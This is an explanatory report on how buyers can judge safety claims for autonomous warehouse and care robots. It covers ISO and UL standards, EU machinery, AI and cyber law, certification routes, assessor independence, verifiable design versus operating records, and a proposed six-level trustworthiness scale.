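ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete application, including tools and surrounding equipment. The distinction matters because, as Devitt and colleagues note, even a slow, low-force robot can hurt someone, depending on the tool it holds. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and absorbed earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. The standard is mainly about robot arms. A robot that only carries goods fits better under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, so a buyer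 should ask exactly what a claim of compliance with ISO 10218 covers.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is more relevant to acceptance because it requires a safety case. It lists what the case must address and calls for independent assessment and measurements taken in service. But it doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the robot, so two makers could both follow it and accept different contact rates. The buyer still has to read the claim in the safety case.

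Robots that must balance actively can fall if someone cuts their power, so ISO has been preparing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1. It was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer should check its status before accepting a claim of compliance.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to that software or its configuration.

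These rules would help the buyer of the warehouse robot, though they leave gaps. The robot must identify its software but need not back this up with attestation. The control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders, which leaves room for dispute about what a maker should have foreseen. The robot must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must also keep data on safety decisions for one year. These logs are meant for responding to requests from national authorities, so a buyer who wants to read them should secure access in the purchase contract.

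After delivery, a change legally counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires certain new protective measures. A scheduled software update will often not qualify. But a planned update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's did, so the legal definition is not a reliable guide to which tests the owner needs to repeat.

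The regulation's general rules are hard to apply to balancing robots. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to the motors concerned. A humanoid may need an operational stop to stay upright, which keeps the motors powered while the machine monitors that it remains stopped. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, so a maker that lets a humanoid collapse would have to explain why this is safe for the person beside it.

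The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, move machinery into the group of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. A robot maker should therefore not need separate conformity assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

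The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A robot that goes on sale in early 2027 may therefore have to meet the general machinery requirements more than a year before the AI requirements apply. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

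The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to other devices or networks. As adopted in 2024, it required makers to report actively exploited weaknesses from 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then handle weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and draw up a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the product. They don't have to publish this list, so the buyer should ask for it.

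### What a certificate attests

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body determining that a system complies with regulations. They stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. They also found that most existing standards barely addressed autonomy or uncertainty. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that the nuclear industry has a certification body that describes the evidence it needs, whereas domestic assistants had no such body.

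In Europe, the CE mark on a machine is the manufacturer's own indication that it complies. Whether anyone else has checked depends on the assessment route. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the routes in the Machinery Regulation's annexes:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Internal production control | The maker assesses the machine itself |
| Type-examination | An outside body examines the design, usually with a specimen |
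| Full quality assurance | An outside body assesses the maker's quality system |
| Unit verification | An outside body examines the individual machine |

Only unit verification examines the particular robot a customer receives. A type-examination certificate can be correct even if an installer later copies the wrong braking settings to the robot.

As adopted in 2023, the regulation required an outside body to assess safety functions that depend on self-evolving behaviour and machine learning. A maker might argue that a person detector whose weights never change after training does not evolve, and so doesn't need this assessment. The buyer should ask which assessment route the maker used and why.

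A certificate does not establish that the robot suits a particular warehouse, because the certifier may never have seen the dusty dock there and assessed the software that existed at the time. Devitt and colleagues expect frequent updates to make slow, one-off certification impractical, so they propose automated assurance, in which software continually checks that robots follow their rules. These checks could detect a forbidden software version within minutes, but not whether a permitted version brakes too late on an untested floor. Robots in mines or under water may also be out of contact with the checking software.

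### Who should be independent of whom

The people who choose the test cases should be independent of the robot's developers, because developers tend to test the situations they thought of. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says independent evaluation matters most when developers would otherwise choose the scenarios or interpret unclear results. For example, a tester has to decide whether a robot that brushes a loose sleeve has touched a person.

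The assessor should not have written the safety case or sold advice on it, and its fee should not depend on the result. The maker normally pays for certification, so complete financial independence is rare. A buyer of many robots can hire its own assessor. A small buyer can at least ask who chose the assessor and whether another one had already refused to certify the robot.

A technician other than the installer who copied the files should read the hashes, and people who did not approve the robot should investigate any accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out parts of certification on its behalf. This gave the agency access to engineers who knew the aircraft well, but also made it dependent on what those engineers passed on. Independent assessors need the same technical access, or they can do little more than check that the paperwork is complete.

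### Verifiable design or reliance on records

Researchers agree that a robot with a safety-critical job needs more than a good demonstration. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call for justified confidence before deployment in such roles. Researchers disagree about where that confidence can come from.

Kerstin Eder's group in Bristol and Michael Fisher's in Manchester favour designing robots so that others can verify them. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) calls a system verifiable if a person or tool can check whether it meets its requirements and specification. It recommends that designers treat verifiability as a primary aim, alongside safety and performance.

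*Soft Gripping* (Abeywickrama, Le and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a warehouse gripper for groceries, pairing requirements that have measurable limits with ways to check them. For example, the gripper's force must not exceed 2 newtons when it holds an egg, which a functional test can establish. The gripper must also succeed 95% of the time in holding items for ten seconds without dropping them. By the formula for clean records, 59 successes without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence.

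The list of checking methods does not cover two of the engineering requirements, including that the gripper must hold an item in any orientation. It also covers none of the ethical requirements, such as not exploiting people's tendency to trust familiar shapes. These may be worthwhile aims, but a buyer could not yet use the list to verify them.

Fisher and colleagues also argue for explicit decisions because an investigator sometimes needs to know why a system acted. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in memory or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The warehouse robot might enter a closed aisle because its map is old or because it has to clear a fire exit. An engineer could tell these reasons apart if the robot had explicit rules and beliefs, but with a learned controller she might have only its movement as evidence.

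The opposing view is that robots able to handle varied, untidy work depend on learned components that nobody can verify as a whole. On this view, people can rely on such robots for now only because of their records, strict limits on their use, and a company that pays for the harm they cause. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) concede part of this in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop that Fisher attended. They write that rule-based systems are often easier to verify but learned ones typically scale better, and they consider the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. They also note that industry does not regularly use some established academic techniques.

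Records are stronger evidence for a large fleet than for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need just over a day to collect the encounters that would take the warehouse's robot three years. The fleet's records can be combined this way only if the robots run the same version in similar places. The first customers also bear most of the risk. For rarer harms, even that fleet would need 30 years of records to support a claim that it causes fewer than one serious injury in ten years. Rouff and Watkins (2022) observe in *Assured Autonomy Survey* that driverless cars had accidents after millions of miles of testing. Records are still useful, but a record of ordinary use can't rule out a planted trigger.

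Limits work even when the robot's controller is unverified. If a gate keeps everyone out of the narrow aisles, a mistake by the robot there can damage only goods. The gate's lock and the speed limiter must then work every time, so they need to be verified, but they are much simpler than the controller.

Liability gives the maker a reason to find faults and compensates some of the people those faults injure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But compensation comes after the injury, and a start-up may have neither the money nor the insurance to pay it. If the warehouse relies on liability, it should check the maker's insurance as carefully as it checks the maker's test log.

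The case for verifiable design is stronger for stopping the warehouse robot, because engineers can write the rule in one line, prove that a small program follows it, and measure the brakes. Confidence in detection still depends on trials and records. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* similarly describes verification at design time as only a partial solution. Engineers can also rely on records for learned route planning, since a bad route mostly causes delays once the braking program can override the route planner.

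The argument for records, close supervision and a narrow range of tasks is much stronger for a care robot that lifts patients. It can hurt someone by gripping too hard, moving too fast or letting go, and stopping may also be dangerous. A small program that has been proved correct can limit the robot's force and speed, but it can't confirm that the robot has correctly located the patient's arm.

Engineers can sometimes add verification to an existing robot. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching debris in space. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for its existing software and added runtime monitors, which detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. Physical trials revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. Owners of older robots may be able to do similar work, although this project depended on access to the software and on its division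 into separate parts.

Salehi Fathabadi's *The Trust-Safety Divide* raises a different objection to verified designs. It argues that inspectors and operators can't read formal proofs, so the proofs don't make them trust the robot. The surveys the paper cites cover business use of AI in general, so they are weak evidence about robots with proofs. But the practical problem is real, because an operator who doesn't understand why a verified train brakes may override it. The warehouse's inspector needs the proof's assumptions in plain language more than she needs the proof.

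### Graded levels of trustworthiness

In July 2026, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposed six levels to replace the choice between trustworthy and untrustworthy. A level applies to a robot in a particular configuration, task and place, so one robot can have several levels.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness for deployment |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous supervision |
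| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, with recovery from specified problems |
| T4 | Several tasks, and foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays justified as tasks, software and conditions change |

In the proposal, a warehouse robot that picks and places specified goods is an example of T3. The robot in the main aisles might qualify if it can also detect weakened brakes and respond by slowing down or asking for help. If its maker supplied only the record of 3,000 encounters, the robot would probably be at T0. The weakest safety-critical area sets the overall level, so excellent navigation could not make up for missing evidence about the brakes. A level can also fall when evidence expires or monitoring stops.

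The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. It describes itself as an analytical scheme, not a certification scheme, and leaves it to standards in each field to define acceptable risk. Until those standards exist, two competent assessors could give the same robot different levels.

The levels also combine the strength of the evidence with the range of things the robot does. A robot that follows one fixed route under continuous supervision, with proven brakes and ten years of clean records, fits the description of T1, while a more versatile robot with less evidence might reach T3. The proposal allows a narrow industrial system to support a claim at T4, but its definition of T4 requires several tasks or combinations of skills. A buyer who compares only the numbers could therefore choose the robot with the weaker evidence. Grading the evidence and the range of tasks separately would avoid this.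 A maker that advertises a level should also state the configuration, task and area it applies to, because "T3" alone could describe a robot in an aisle where nobody is allowed to walk.
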